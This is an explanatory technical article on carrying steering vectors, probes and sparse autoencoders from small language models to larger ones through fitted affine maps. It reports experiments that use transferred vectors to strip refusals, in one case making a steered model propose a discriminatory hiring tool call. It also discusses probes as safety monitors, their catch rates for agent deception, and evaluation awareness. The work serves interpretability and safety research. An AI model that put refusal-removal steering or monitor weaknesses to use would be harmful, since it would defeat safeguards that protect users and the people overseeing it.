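# Small models as proxies for finding and tuning interventions in large models

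## Steering, probing and what a small model can stand in for

Language models compute long lists of numbers as they process text, and developers can read or change these numbers directly. Adding a suitable vector to them while the model writes can make it more likely to refuse a request or less likely to flatter the user. A simple classifier applied to them can flag a dangerous prompt. Neither technique changes the model's weights, but both require trial and error to set up, and each trial uses more compute on a large model. Researchers therefore do part of the work on a smaller *source model* and transfer the result to a larger *target model*. How well this works depends on how similar the two models are internally and on what the researchers transfer.

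### Layers, activations and model families

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A layer has two parts: attention, which moves information from one token to another, and a multilayer perceptron, a small network that works on each token separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the vector that runs through the stack as a communication channel and call it the *residual stream*. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output back:

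h(next layer) = h + F(h)

Here h is the vector that reaches a layer, and F is what the layer computes from it. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. The vector for one token at one layer is called an *activation*. After the last layer, the model turns the activation into a probability for every possible next token. Since each layer's output is simply added to the stream, a developer can add a vector as well, and later layers will process it along with everything else.

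Companies usually release models in families. Models in a family share a tokenizer (the rule for splitting text into tokens) and have similar training data and much the same design, but they differ in width (the length of an activation) and depth (the number of layers). In Google's Gemma 2 family, an activation has 2,304 numbers in the model with 2 billion parameters and 3,584 in the model with 9 billion. The table lists the families in which *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) and *PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) carried interventions from a smaller model to larger ones. "B" means billions of parameters, and a suffix such as "A3B" means that the model uses 3 billion parameters for each token.

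| Family | Source model (layers) | Target models (layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 1.7B (28) | 8B (36), 30B-A3B (48), 235B-A22B (94) |
| Qwen3.5 | 9B (32) | 27B (64) |
| Ministral 3 | 8B (34) | 14B (40) |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B (32) | 70B (80) |

Layer 20 is about 70% of the way through the smallest of these Qwen3 models but about 20% of the way through the largest. So researchers often compare layers by *relative depth*, a layer's position as a fraction of the model's total number of layers.

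Individual numbers in an activation do not correspond between models either. Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no preferred axes, because rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. So there is no reason to expect two separately trained models to use the same axes, even if their activations have the same number of entries.

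### Steering vectors

A *steering vector* is a direction that a developer adds to activations during generation in order to change behaviour. A widely used recipe for making one, *contrastive activation addition*, comes from Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They took multiple-choice questions about a behaviour, such as sycophancy or refusal, and made two copies of each. One copy ended with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, the other with the letter of the opposite answer. They ran both copies through the model, recorded the activation at the answer letter in a chosen layer, and averaged over many pairs:

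v = mean(h positive) − mean(h negative)

The two copies differ in a single token, so most of what has nothing to do with the behaviour cancels out. What remains is a direction, v, that points from the absence of the behaviour towards its presence. To use it, the developer adds it back at the same layer while the model generates text. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, write this step as

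h′ = h + α · v/|v|

Dividing v by its length |v| leaves only its direction, and the *strength* α sets how far to push along that direction, or against it if α is negative. In one example from Panickssery and colleagues, a user suggests eating only dessert at every meal. Llama 2 7B Chat replies that this is a great idea when a sycophancy vector is added at layer 13 with a multiplier of 2, but explains why the diet is unhealthy when the multiplier is −2.

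Steering strengths from different papers cannot be compared directly, because the papers scale the vector differently. Panickssery and colleagues multiply the raw vector without dividing by its length. Vitenko scales the added vector to the length of the current activation, so a strength of 1 adds a vector as long as the activation. Strength has a ceiling under any convention. Panickssery and colleagues found that large multipliers made the generated text worse, so they limited the range.

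Steering is also less reliable than a well-chosen example suggests. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of contrastive activation addition on individual inputs across 40 datasets. For every behaviour, some inputs responded much more than others, and in several datasets the vector had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the inputs. Part of the variation came from irrelevant features of the format, such as whether the desired answer was labelled A or B, even though the researchers had balanced the labels beforehand. A vector can therefore work well on average and still be unreliable, on a model of any size.

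### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A *probe* leaves the model's behaviour alone and only reads its activations. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, credit the linear version to Alain and Bengio in 2016. It computes a score from an activation h,

score = w · h + b

where the weights w and the offset b come from training on labelled examples. For a whole prompt, the simplest approach is to average the scores of its tokens. If the result exceeds a threshold, the probe raises an alarm. The weights w form a vector of the same length as the activation, so a linear probe is, like a steering vector, a direction in one particular model's activation space.

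Probes are attractive as monitors because they use activations the model already computes, so they add almost nothing to the cost of running it. A second language model that reads every conversation could double that cost. Kramár and colleagues developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google DeepMind now runs such probes in user-facing versions of Gemini.

The usual measure of a probe's quality is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect probe reaches 100%, and random guessing gives 50%. In a worked example in *Undercurrent* (2026), a linear probe on a single residual-stream activation per comment separated toxic from harmless comments with an AUROC of 82–85%.

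AUROC summarizes performance over all possible thresholds, but a monitor in use has only one, which must be strict enough that false alarms don't overwhelm the people who check them. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for detecting falsification by AI agents had an AUROC of 97.9%, but it caught only 56.8% of the deceptive runs at a threshold that raised a false alarm on 2% of neutral turns. When the threshold was set for a 1% false alarm rate, it caught 18.9%.

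A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a network trained to break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Its encoder computes the strength of each feature, and its decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up the active features' directions. The SAEs that Bello and colleagues used for the two Gemma 2 models have 16,384 features each, several times the width of the activations. Researchers can often give a feature a plain label, such as "dogs" or "French", and then steer with its direction.

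### Why start on a smaller model

Panickssery and colleagues computed a steering vector in less than five minutes on a single graphics processor, because the model only has to process the examples and no training takes place. Finding out where and how strongly to apply the vector takes most of the effort. Nobody knows the best layer in advance, so researchers try them all. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) describes such a sweep on models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, with a separate vector for every layer. The largest model has 80 layers, so testing each one at five strengths on 50 questions would take 20,000 runs for a single behaviour. Long answers that someone then has to grade would add to the work.

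Labelled data add to the work. Some labels belong to the text: a comment is toxic whichever model reads it, so on a new model the developer only has to collect the activations again, though in the *Undercurrent* example this took up nearly all of the running time. Other labels describe what a model did, and the developer has to gather these afresh for each model. In their experiments on harmful tool calls, Bonás and colleagues split 108 scenarios into separate sets for building the direction, choosing the layer, choosing the strength and testing the result, so that no choice was judged on the data used to make it. Choosing the layer alone took 2,560 responses per model, each of which had to be checked for a harmful call. Well-behaved models may also produce too few harmful responses to estimate a direction, in which case a smaller or less carefully trained related model can supply the missing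 examples.

Some interpretability tools must themselves be trained. Vitenko used a pair of networks that translate activations into written explanations and back. One of the networks is a full copy of the model being studied. Training the pair already took a lot of compute for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and for a model with 235 billion, the copy alone would be more than a hundred times larger.

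### Object, settings and conclusion

Work on a source model produces an *object* (a direction, a probe or an SAE), *settings* (mainly the layer and strength at which the object worked) and a *conclusion* (that the intervention has the intended effect with tolerable side effects). A developer can transfer any of these to the target model, but each in turn requires stronger assumptions about how similar the two models are.

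Moving the object has the fewest requirements. The target model must have a direction that plays the same role, and the developer must have a way to find it. Bonás and colleagues note that the numbers can't simply be copied, because the two models' coordinates differ. The common solution is an affine map, a matrix multiplication plus a constant offset, fitted to activations of both models on the same texts. If the mapped direction is too weak or works better at another depth, the developer can correct this by tuning on the target. Some objects transfer better than others. Vitenko found that a single mapped direction shortened the reasoning of every larger Qwen3 model in the test. The translation tool, which has to handle any activation, transferred less well. Through fitted maps, it recovered 33–39% of the variation in the activations of two larger models, compared with 63% in the model it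 came from.

An early example shows that an intervention can transfer separately from its settings. *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LM-Steer, which modifies the output word embeddings rather than the residual stream between layers. These embeddings are the vectors that a model compares with its final activation to score each possible next word. A learned matrix W changes every embedding e into e + εWe, where ε is the strength. The researchers trained W to make GPT2-large (762 million parameters) less toxic. To transfer W to another model, they fitted a linear map H from the target's embeddings to GPT2-large's, using 4,000 common words that both vocabularies shared, and inserted the matrix HᵀWH into the target.

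The transferred matrix reduced toxicity in all the target models, which ranged from the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to GPT-J (6 billion). Toxicity was measured as the average score, from 0 to 1, of the most toxic continuation per prompt. In the smallest GPT-2, it was 0.527 without steering, 0.307 with the transferred matrix and 0.296 with a matrix trained directly on that model. The gap between the two matrices was larger in the medium-sized GPT-2, which scored 0.308 with the transferred matrix and 0.215 with its own. Because the map between models was imprecise and generation became unstable at large values of the steering strength ε, Han and colleagues cut ε to a tenth of the value they had used on the source model.

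A developer who reuses a small model's settings in a large one has to assume that both models do the same kind of work at the same relative depth and that steering of a given strength affects both equally. The best layers are sometimes similar. Panickssery and colleagues found the strongest steering effect around layer 13 in Llama 2 7B and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13B version. But *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found a large difference between the base versions of Gemma 2 when probing for signs that a model recognises a test. The best layer was 16 in the 2B model, more than halfway up, and 4 in the 9B model, a tenth of the way up. Chance may account for some of this gap because the probes were weak, with a best AUROC of 67% and 76% and an average over all layers close to guessing. A developer who looked only at the small model could not have known about the gap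 at all.

The conclusion is the hardest thing to carry over. A developer who skips the test on the target model assumes that all the layers above the intervention respond as they did in the source model, on every kind of input that matters, and with the same side effects. Some evidence supports a weaker version of this assumption. Tan and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B with Qwen 1.5 14B, which differs in family, size and training history, and gave each model its own steering vectors. Behaviours that were easy to steer in one tended to be easy to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77. The correlation fell to 0.59 with extra instructions in the prompt. A smaller model can therefore help a developer decide which behaviours are worth trying, but with correlations of this size, many individual behaviours could still respond in one model and hardly at all in the other.

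Vitenko used a fitted map to transfer a steering direction from Qwen3-1.7B to 8B, 30B and 235B models. The direction was applied about 70% of the way up every model, and a small sweep of layers on the 8B model found nothing clearly better. The source model's strength of 1.0 did not carry over, and tuning on each target gave 0.75 for the 8B and 30B models and 1.5 for the 235B model. Vitenko also measured reasoning length and answer accuracy again on every target instead of relying on the source model's results.

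## How a direction is carried from one model into another

A steering vector from Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 numbers, but the 9B model's activations have 3,584, so the vector can't be added to them directly. Padding it with zeros wouldn't help, because the two models also represent features along different directions.

Copying a steering vector unchanged often fails even between models of equal width. In *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) copied vectors between Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, whose activations have the same number of dimensions. They tested the copies on two-choice questions about seven behaviours, such as sycophancy and refusal. For most behaviours, the steered models gave the intended answer a probability close to 50%, the same as guessing. Multiplying the vectors by a random matrix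 had much the same effect. A fitted map worked far better. For willingness to coordinate with other AI systems, it raised the probability in Llama 2 from 30% to 75%, as much as a vector derived from Llama 2 itself did.

The fitted map is usually affine:

h_T = A h_S + p

Here h_S is an activation in the source model and h_T is the target model's activation on the same text. The matrix A has one column for each number in the source activation and one row for each number in the target activation, so it converts the source activation to the target's size and axes. The offset p is the same for every input.

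### Why an affine map might exist

Bello and colleagues' Linear Representation Transferability hypothesis gives a reason to expect such a map. They hypothesize that if two models have the same tokenizer and training data, then for some pair of layers, a single affine map can closely approximate the target's activations from the source's on any text similar to the training data.

The argument starts from the idea that models represent concepts as directions, called features, and that an activation is a weighted sum of the features active on the current input. Suppose both models learn the same large set of features. Write these as the rows of a matrix W, with each row longer than an activation in either model. For an input x, let c(x) list the strength of every feature, nearly all of them zero. The shared description of the input is then

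u = Wᵀ c(x)

Neither model has room for all of u, so each compresses it with a matrix of its own and adds a constant:

h_S = P_Sᵀ u + b_S

h_T = P_Tᵀ u + b_T

Solving the source's equation for u and inserting the result into the target's equation gives

h_T = A h_S + p, with A = P_Tᵀ (P_Sᵀ)⁺ and p = b_T − A b_S

The symbol ⁺ means the pseudo-inverse, the closest substitute for an inverse when a matrix has none. In effect, A undoes the source's compression as far as possible and then applies the target's.

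The derivation only works if the same u appears in both equations. At the chosen layers, the two models must therefore have the same features active on every input, and at the same strengths up to an overall scale, which A can absorb. The derivation fails if the target computes a feature that the other model doesn't, or if the two layers are at different stages of processing. Bello and colleagues therefore recommend layers at similar relative depth.

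Even if all this holds, the equation is probably not exact, because the source's compression discards part of u and the pseudo-inverse can't recover it. The equation is exact only if the target also discards everything the source discards, which is unlikely when the target is the larger model. The hypothesis itself is only that the match is approximate.

An experiment by Bello and colleagues shows a loss of this kind. They trained two maps to the activations of Gemma 2 9B, one from the 2B model's activations and the other from its SAE feature strengths. The second map had a lower error on held-out text (5.44 against 5.94), and steering through it was more effective. This fits the idea that compression loses information, although the second map also has more freedom to fit the data because it has 16,384 inputs and the first has 2,304.

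Bello and colleagues' most direct test of shared features compares the decoders of two SAEs, one trained on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and the other on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Each decoder is a list of 16,384 feature directions. If both lists are compressed versions of one shared list, a single matrix should turn the 9B model's directions into the 2B model's. They fitted this matrix by least squares and measured the mismatch with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared errors. It was about 114 over nearly 38 million entries, and random matrices of the same size gave much larger errors. They consider this strong evidence that the two models share features.

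However, an error of 114 is about what unrelated directions would leave if, as is common in SAE training, every feature direction has length 1. The whole 2B decoder would then have a norm of √16,384 = 128, so an error of 114 would leave 79% of its squared length unexplained. Unrelated directions would leave an error of about 113, because a fit with 3,584 free coefficients explains about 22% of the squared length of any 16,384 unrelated values by chance. The random matrices may have done worse only because their entries were larger.

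A poor match here wouldn't be evidence against the hypothesis either, because separately trained SAEs number their features in arbitrary order and the test pairs features by number. Bello and colleagues explicitly assume that the orders match. The evidence for the hypothesis therefore comes from maps between activations and from what those maps can do.

### Fitting the map

To fit a map, a developer picks a layer in each model, runs the same texts through both, and records the activations. If the models share a tokenizer, the activations can be paired token by token. Each pair is an anchor for the fit, which looks for the A and p that make the total squared error as small as possible:

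minimize Σ |A h_S + p − h_T|²

This problem has an exact solution. Subtract the average activation from each model's data, and put the results side by side as the columns of X for the source and Y for the target. Then

A = Y Xᵀ (X Xᵀ + λI)⁻¹

p = mean(h_T) − A · mean(h_S)

where I is the identity matrix. With λ = 0 this is ordinary least squares. A positive λ turns it into ridge regression, which penalizes large entries in A and so makes the map less sensitive to noise in the anchors. Vitenko used ridge regression for the Qwen3 models and fitted two separate maps, one in each direction.

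Fitting A requires many anchors. For a map from Gemma 2 2B to 9B, A has about 8.3 million entries, and each of the target's 3,584 numbers has its own regression on 2,304 inputs. With fewer anchors than inputs, a perfect fit is nearly always possible, so it isn't evidence that the map works on new text. Bello and colleagues used ten million tokens, mostly from the Pile, a large public text collection. They trained the map by gradient descent instead of solving for it, and training took about 200 minutes on one machine.

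Before fitting the map, Bonás and colleagues centre the activations and keep only each model's principal components, the directions in which its activations vary most across the anchors. Ridge regression then predicts the target's components from the source's, and a last step converts the prediction back into a full activation. They chose the number of components by the error on separate anchors, which gave 256 for all three pairs of models. The regression therefore has 65,536 coefficients instead of several million. However, the map ignores any part of a steering vector that lies outside the source's 256 components.

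Models with different tokenizers split text at different places, so their activations can't be paired token by token. Huang and colleagues used one activation per text, which let them connect Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2. They solved for the matrix exactly and left out the offset.

The choice of texts also matters, because directions that vary little across the anchors have little influence on a least-squares fit. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) may have encountered this problem in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, where they fitted a map between the chat versions of two Gemma 2 models on ordinary web text and left out all special tokens. Steering vectors for following instructions transferred poorly. The researchers suspect the cause was the markers that chat models place around each turn, since the vectors came from the end of the prompt, next to these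 markers, but the map's training text contained none. For chat models, Bello and colleagues mixed chat logs into the training text.

The anchors need not show the behaviour. Bonás and colleagues fitted their maps on harmless requests only, and the transferred directions still raised the rate of harmful tool calls in all three larger models. Huang and colleagues compared maps fitted on texts about seven different behaviours and found them very similar. The maps scored between 0.87 and 0.95 on an index where identical matrices score 1, while random matrices scored at most 0.13. But texts about the target behaviour can help a great deal. A harmfulness vector from Llama 3.1 made Llama 2 give harmful answers to 96% of test prompts when the map was fitted on such texts, compared with 36% when it was fitted on other texts.

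Researchers disagree about whether the map should be affine. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* cites work by Oozeer and colleagues, who mostly used a nonlinear network and reported mixed or negative results for affine maps. *Thinking in Different Spaces* (2026) argues for an affine map because a nonlinear one could bend each region of the space separately, fitting one model's representations to another's even if the two don't match. An affine map also suits steering vectors better because it turns a given direction in the source model into one fixed direction in the target, whereas the result of a nonlinear map would depend on the activation the vector is added to.

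### Stitching two models together

Chen and colleagues train a map and its reverse at the same time. Call the map from the small model to the large one U(h_S) = A h_S + p, and the map back D(h_T) = B h_T + q. Training minimizes the sum of four errors, each averaged over the numbers in the activation:

|U(h_S) − h_T|² + |D(h_T) − h_S|² + |D(U(h_S)) − h_S|² + |U(D(h_T)) − h_T|²

The first two terms train each map to predict the other model's activation. The last two penalize any difference between an activation and the result of mapping it to the other model's space and back. Chen and colleagues tried several weights for these round-trip terms and chose to weight all four terms equally. They found that matching activations was enough without training the maps directly on next-word prediction, which would have required computing gradients through the upper layers of both models.

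A developer needs both maps because different objects travel by different routes. A steering vector goes up into the large model through A. A probe takes the activation down instead: the developer maps the large model's activation into the small model's space and applies the old probe there. Multiplying this out gives an ordinary linear probe on the large model:

w · (B h_T + q) + b = (Bᵀw) · h_T + (w · q + b)

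The new weights are Bᵀw. The map's offset q only shifts the score by a constant, so it matters for the alarm threshold but not for the AUROC. An SAE uses both maps, with D before its encoder and U after its decoder.

Chen and colleagues also tested the maps by stitching models together. They ran a text through the lower layers of one model, mapped the activations, and used the upper layers of the other to predict the next token. They measured the cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual next token, so lower is better. Each percentage in the table compares the stitched model's loss with that of the model that supplied the upper layers.

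| Models (small, large) | Small alone | Large alone | Small into large | Large into small | Small, up and back | Large, down and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M, 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 (+27%) | 4.21 (+17%) | 3.62 (under +1%) | 3.29 (+4.7%) |
| GPT-2 small, medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 (+11%) | 3.35 (+9.1%) | 3.07 (under +1%) | 2.81 (+1.4%) |
| Gemma 2 2B, 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 (+39%) | 2.73 (+8.3%) | 2.53 (under +1%) | 2.66 (+13%) |

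The Gemma pair loses the most when the small model's activations are mapped into the large model. A loss of 2.36 corresponds to choosing among about 11 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 3.28 to choosing among about 27. Chen and colleagues explain that the weaker model limits the combination, since the large model's upper layers can't use information that the small model never computed. That accounts well for GPT-2, where the stitched model does almost exactly as well as the small model alone, but not for Pythia or Gemma, where it does worse. In those pairs, the large model evidently can't make full use of what the small model did compute, at least in the form the map delivers.

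The round trip from the small model raises its loss by less than 1% for all three pairs. This shows that D can undo U, which is what the training rewarded. The activation never passes through the large model's layers, so the result is little evidence about whether the large model can use the mapped activation. The round trip from the large model is more informative. Compressing the 9B model's activations to 2,304 numbers and expanding them again raises its loss by 13%, so the model was using information that is lost in the process.

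Vitenko measured a similar round trip in Qwen3. Activations mapped into the 1.7B model's space and back kept 58% of their variation when they came from the 8B model and 69% when they came from the 30B model. Losses of this size would be serious for anyone replacing a large model's lower layers with a small model's. Steering requires much less, because the map only has to carry one direction correctly.

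### Maps that do not pair activations

Two methods avoid comparing the models' activations. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) introduces Emb2Emb, which fits the map on output embeddings, as Han and colleagues had done for LM-Steer. Emb2Emb draws 100,000 tokens at random, looks up each token's output embedding in both models, and fits a matrix from one set to the other by least squares, without an offset. Fitting the matrix doesn't require running text through either model. The method then applies this matrix to steering vectors from the middle layers.

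Lee and colleagues offer an explanation for why a map between word vectors might also work for a vector from a middle layer. Adding a token's output embedding to the final activation makes that token more likely, and a vector added to the residual stream at an earlier layer can still be present at the end. The output embeddings closest to a steering vector also tend to belong to related words. For example, when they reversed a vector for preferring immediate rewards, taken from a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters, its nearest neighbours included "wait", "delay" and "future". A map that lines up the words should therefore also roughly line up a vector that promotes some of them.

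This requires tokens to be arranged similarly in the two models' embeddings. To check, Lee and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between every pair of 20,000 tokens in each model, then correlated these similarities across models. The correlations were high for GPT-2 and for the output embeddings of Llama 3. In Llama 3 models with separate input and output embeddings, the input embeddings matched poorly, so a developer has to use the output embeddings. Correlations were also low for Gemma 2, but Bello and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both transferred steering vectors between Gemma 2 models with maps fitted on activations. Poorly matched embeddings therefore don't rule out a useful map between the layers above them.

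*EXPERTSTEER* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents the other method. It takes a steering vector from an "expert" model, such as one specialized in medicine or mathematics, which can be larger or smaller than the target. For each layer of the expert, the method trains an autoencoder with an affine encoder and an affine decoder, using 2,000 examples. The encoder maps the expert's activation to a vector as long as the target's activations, and the decoder learns to reconstruct the original activation from that vector. The trained encoder then converts the expert's steering vector for use in the target.

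The training objective depends on the target only through its width. If the target is wider than the expert, an encoder that pads the expert's activation with zeros allows perfect reconstruction, and so does one that also rotates the padded activation. Training doesn't favour the target's axes over any others, so there is no reason to expect the converted vector to mean the same thing in the target.

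Wang and colleagues nevertheless report improvements on most benchmarks. For example, the average mathematics score of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 51.4 to 54.9 with a mathematics expert from the Qwen2.5 family. They chose the number of layer pairs (1 to 10) and the strength (from nine values) on a small development set, and this search can find a helpful setting even for a vector that doesn't carry the expert's knowledge. Sending random directions through the same encoders, with the same search, would show how much the expert's direction contributes. Vitenko ran a similar control for the fitted Qwen3 maps. Random source directions made the larger models' answers longer, while the real direction made them shorter.

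When the expert and the target have the same width, Wang and colleagues skip the encoder and add the expert's vector unchanged. In their experiments, they do this only within a model family. Copying may be reasonable between a model and its fine-tuned versions, which start from the same weights, but the chance-level results for copied Llama vectors are evidence against copying between separately trained models.

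### Why the offset has to go

An affine map is fitted to activations, but a steering vector is a difference between activations. This changes how the map should be applied, as a small example shows. Let the source have two numbers per activation and the target three, with

A = [(1, 0), (0, 2), (1, 1)], listed row by row

p = (5, 0, 0)

Suppose the source's activations average (2, 1) on texts that show a behaviour and (1, 1) on texts that don't. The steering vector is the difference, v = (1, 0). Mapping the two averages into the target gives

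A(2, 1) + p = (7, 2, 3)

A(1, 1) + p = (6, 2, 2)

These differ by (1, 0, 1), which is exactly Av. The offset is part of both averages, so it disappears when one is subtracted from the other. A developer who maps v as if it were an activation gets a different result:

Av + p = (6, 0, 1)

The cosine similarity between this vector and the correct one is 0.81, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle.

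The error is worse for a developer who wants to steer both ways. The vector for less of the behaviour, −v, should map to (−1, 0, −1), but with the offset it becomes (4, 0, −1). Its cosine with (6, 0, 1) is 0.92, so the vectors for more and for less of the behaviour would push the target in almost the same direction. The size of the error depends on the offset's length relative to Av. If v were ten times as long, it would map to (15, 0, 10), whose cosine with the correct direction is 0.98.

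Bello and colleagues give the formula Av + p for mapping a steering vector v, where A is a matrix and p is an offset. Their transferred vectors still steered Gemma 2 9B, possibly because p was small compared with Av or because their code left it out. Later papers drop the offset. Bonás and colleagues do so because a direction "has no origin", and Chen and colleagues note that offsets shift the activations without changing the features' directions. Vitenko also maps the direction with only the matrix. ExpertSteer, however, applies the complete encoder, including its constant, to the steering vector.

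Huang et al. and Lee et al. fit a map without an offset, which avoids the mistake of adding the offset to a direction but can cause a smaller error. If the average activation isn't zero, the matrix alone has to map the source model's average onto the target's, and this can distort how it maps other directions. Fitting with an offset and then discarding it avoids both problems.

Most of these methods also rescale the mapped vector, Av, to length 1. The matrix A stretches some directions more than others, so the length of Av is a poor guide to how strongly to apply the vector, and the developer has to set the strength separately.

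### Directions that no map can reach

The matrix A in the example has another limitation, which better data wouldn't fix. Every mapped vector is a combination of A's two columns, (1, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 1). The vector (2, 1, −2) is at right angles to both columns, so no mapped vector has a component along it. Suppose the target's native direction for some behaviour is (1, 0, 0), which lies partly along (2, 1, −2). A mapped vector can then have a cosine of at most about 0.75 with the native direction.

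A matrix can't produce more independent directions than it has input dimensions, so vectors mapped from Gemma 2 2B cover at most 2,304 of Gemma 2 9B's 3,584 dimensions, leaving at least 1,280 that the map can't reach. If the map uses only 256 principal components, it covers at most 256 dimensions.

The effect of the missing dimensions depends on how the target model uses them. Chen and colleagues moved an SAE from Gemma 2 2B to the 9B model without further training. It left 42% of the variation in the 9B model's activations unexplained, compared with 21% in the 2B model. They give the missing dimensions as a partial explanation.

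Chen and colleagues also examined which kinds of features transfer well. They had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping the structure but changing the content. They classed a feature as structural if it was active on every version of a sentence (a feature for the last comma in a list, for example) and as semantic otherwise. They then compared how each feature contributed to next-token predictions before and after transfer from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic ones tended to transfer either well or badly. The classification is noisy, but the result fits their suggestion that larger models use their extra dimensions mainly for more specific meanings. If so, a general behaviour such as answering in French should transfer more reliably than one that depends on a specialized concept.

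Using several source layers could widen the range of directions that can be carried over. In an appendix, Bello and colleagues propose predicting each target layer from all the source's layers, which gives the map many more inputs, but they thought training it would take too much compute. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) has since trained such maps. They carried refusal vectors from Llama 3.2 1B into two larger Llama models far better than maps between layers at the same relative depth did, but they did worse with Qwen2.5 1.5B as the target. Adding layers can only supply information that the small model computes. If the small model never learned a distinction that the large model makes, the developer has to find the direction for it in the large model itself.

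## Steering vectors found in a small model and used in a larger one

A map can predict a larger model's activations well and still be useless for steering, so researchers have to add the transferred vector and see what the larger model does. For comparison, they can add a native direction, built from the larger model's own activations, to estimate how far steering can move that model, and a random direction of the same length to see how much any disturbance of that size would do. All five experiments in this section include native directions, but only the two with the largest target models test random ones in a transfer from a smaller model.

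### Targets with 7 to 9 billion parameters

Huang and colleagues took a harmfulness vector from Qwen2 0.5B and used a map fitted on texts about harmfulness to transfer it to Qwen2 7B. They used a classifier to identify harmful answers. Without steering, the 7B model gave no harmful answers to the test prompts. With the transferred vector, 88% of its answers were harmful (86% according to the paper's text), about the same as with the 7B model's own vector.

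The vector had much less effect on the 0.5B model it came from, making only 54% of its answers harmful even at the best strength. One possible reason is that a very small model that no longer refuses may still write answers too muddled for the classifier to count as harmful. A developer who tested the vector only on the small model would have underestimated its effect on the larger one.

Huang and colleagues ran their random-matrix control only on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They also compared transferred and native vectors on models of that size, using two-choice questions about seven behaviours. The probability of the intended answer never differed by more than 2.1 percentage points between the two kinds of vector. Some of this agreement is weak evidence of transfer, because neither kind of vector had much effect. Llama 2 gave the sycophantic answer a probability of 69.2% without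 steering, 70.1% with its own vector, and 70.0% and 70.2% with vectors from the other two models.

Lee and colleagues tested the same seven behaviours by using Emb2Emb, the map fitted on output embeddings, to carry vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to the 8B model. For each behaviour, they plotted the probability of the matching answer against the strength of the vector. In most cases, the curves for transferred and native vectors had similar shapes, although they did not quantify the similarity. In a second test, they used 1,199 prompts known to draw toxic text from GPT-2. Subtracting a toxicity vector transferred from another size of GPT-2 usually had about the same effect as subtracting the model's own. A map fitted without any middle-layer activations can therefore be good enough to steer the middle layers.

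Bello and colleagues worked with Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In one example, the 9B model continues a sentence that breaks off after "one day you". The unsteered continuation is about a new religion, but steering with a transferred vector for mentions of dogs produces one about a dog-catcher and fleas.

Their main behavioural test was about refusal. They built the vector by subtracting the average activation on 128 harmful requests from the average on 128 ordinary instructions, so adding it shifts the activations for a harmful request towards those for an ordinary one. They then gave harmful requests to the steered models, and GPT-4.1 rated each response as harmless or harmful. As the steering strength changed, the average rating changed in much the same way with transferred and native vectors, both from the 2B model to the 9B model and in the opposite direction. However, each average covers only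 15 responses. When half the responses are harmful, the standard error is about 13 percentage points, so the test could miss a considerable difference between transferred and native vectors.

Bello and colleagues also used 13 sets of two-choice questions from the collection that Tan and colleagues had assembled. For every question, they computed

m = logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻)

where y⁺ is the answer that shows the behaviour, y⁻ is the other answer, and a logit is the score a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities. At each strength, they correlated the values of m under native steering with those under transferred steering. The average correlation ranged from 0.73 for preferring immediate rewards to 0.98 for believing that no humans are watching.

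These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the same 9B model answered the same questions both times. If it leans strongly towards one answer, a weak vector of any kind will leave most of that preference in place. Two vectors with no effect would give a correlation of 1. The average squared difference in m was also small, between 0.005 and 0.096, but that is only informative when compared with how far native steering moved m. Bello and colleagues didn't include a random direction, which would have shown how much of the agreement came from the questions alone. Their refusal test is better evidence, despite its small sample, because the steering visibly changed what the model wrote.

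### Harmful tool calls in models with up to 70 billion parameters

Bonás and colleagues studied requests to misuse software tools. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to filter out job candidates who went to public school or live in poor neighbourhoods. Ministral 3 14B normally refuses and explains that this is discriminatory. When steered with a direction transferred from the 8B model, it proposes a call to the candidate-processing tool that applies this filter.

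The researchers counted a response as harmful if it contained a valid tool call that would change something and advance the harmful request, even if the accompanying text included a refusal. They tried to raise the rate of harmful responses under a system prompt with an instruction to refuse unethical requests, and to lower it under a prompt without that instruction.

To build a direction, they had the source model respond four times to each request in Portuguese, English, Spanish, Chinese and Hindi. Let z be the fraction of the four responses that contain a harmful call, and h the activation at the last token of the prompt. For each language, they averaged

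(z − mean z) · h

over all requests. They then added the five averages and scaled the sum to length 1. Requests that led to more harmful calls than usual get a positive weight, and those that led to fewer get a negative one. If z were always 0 or 1, the result for each language would point the same way as the difference of averages in contrastive activation addition.

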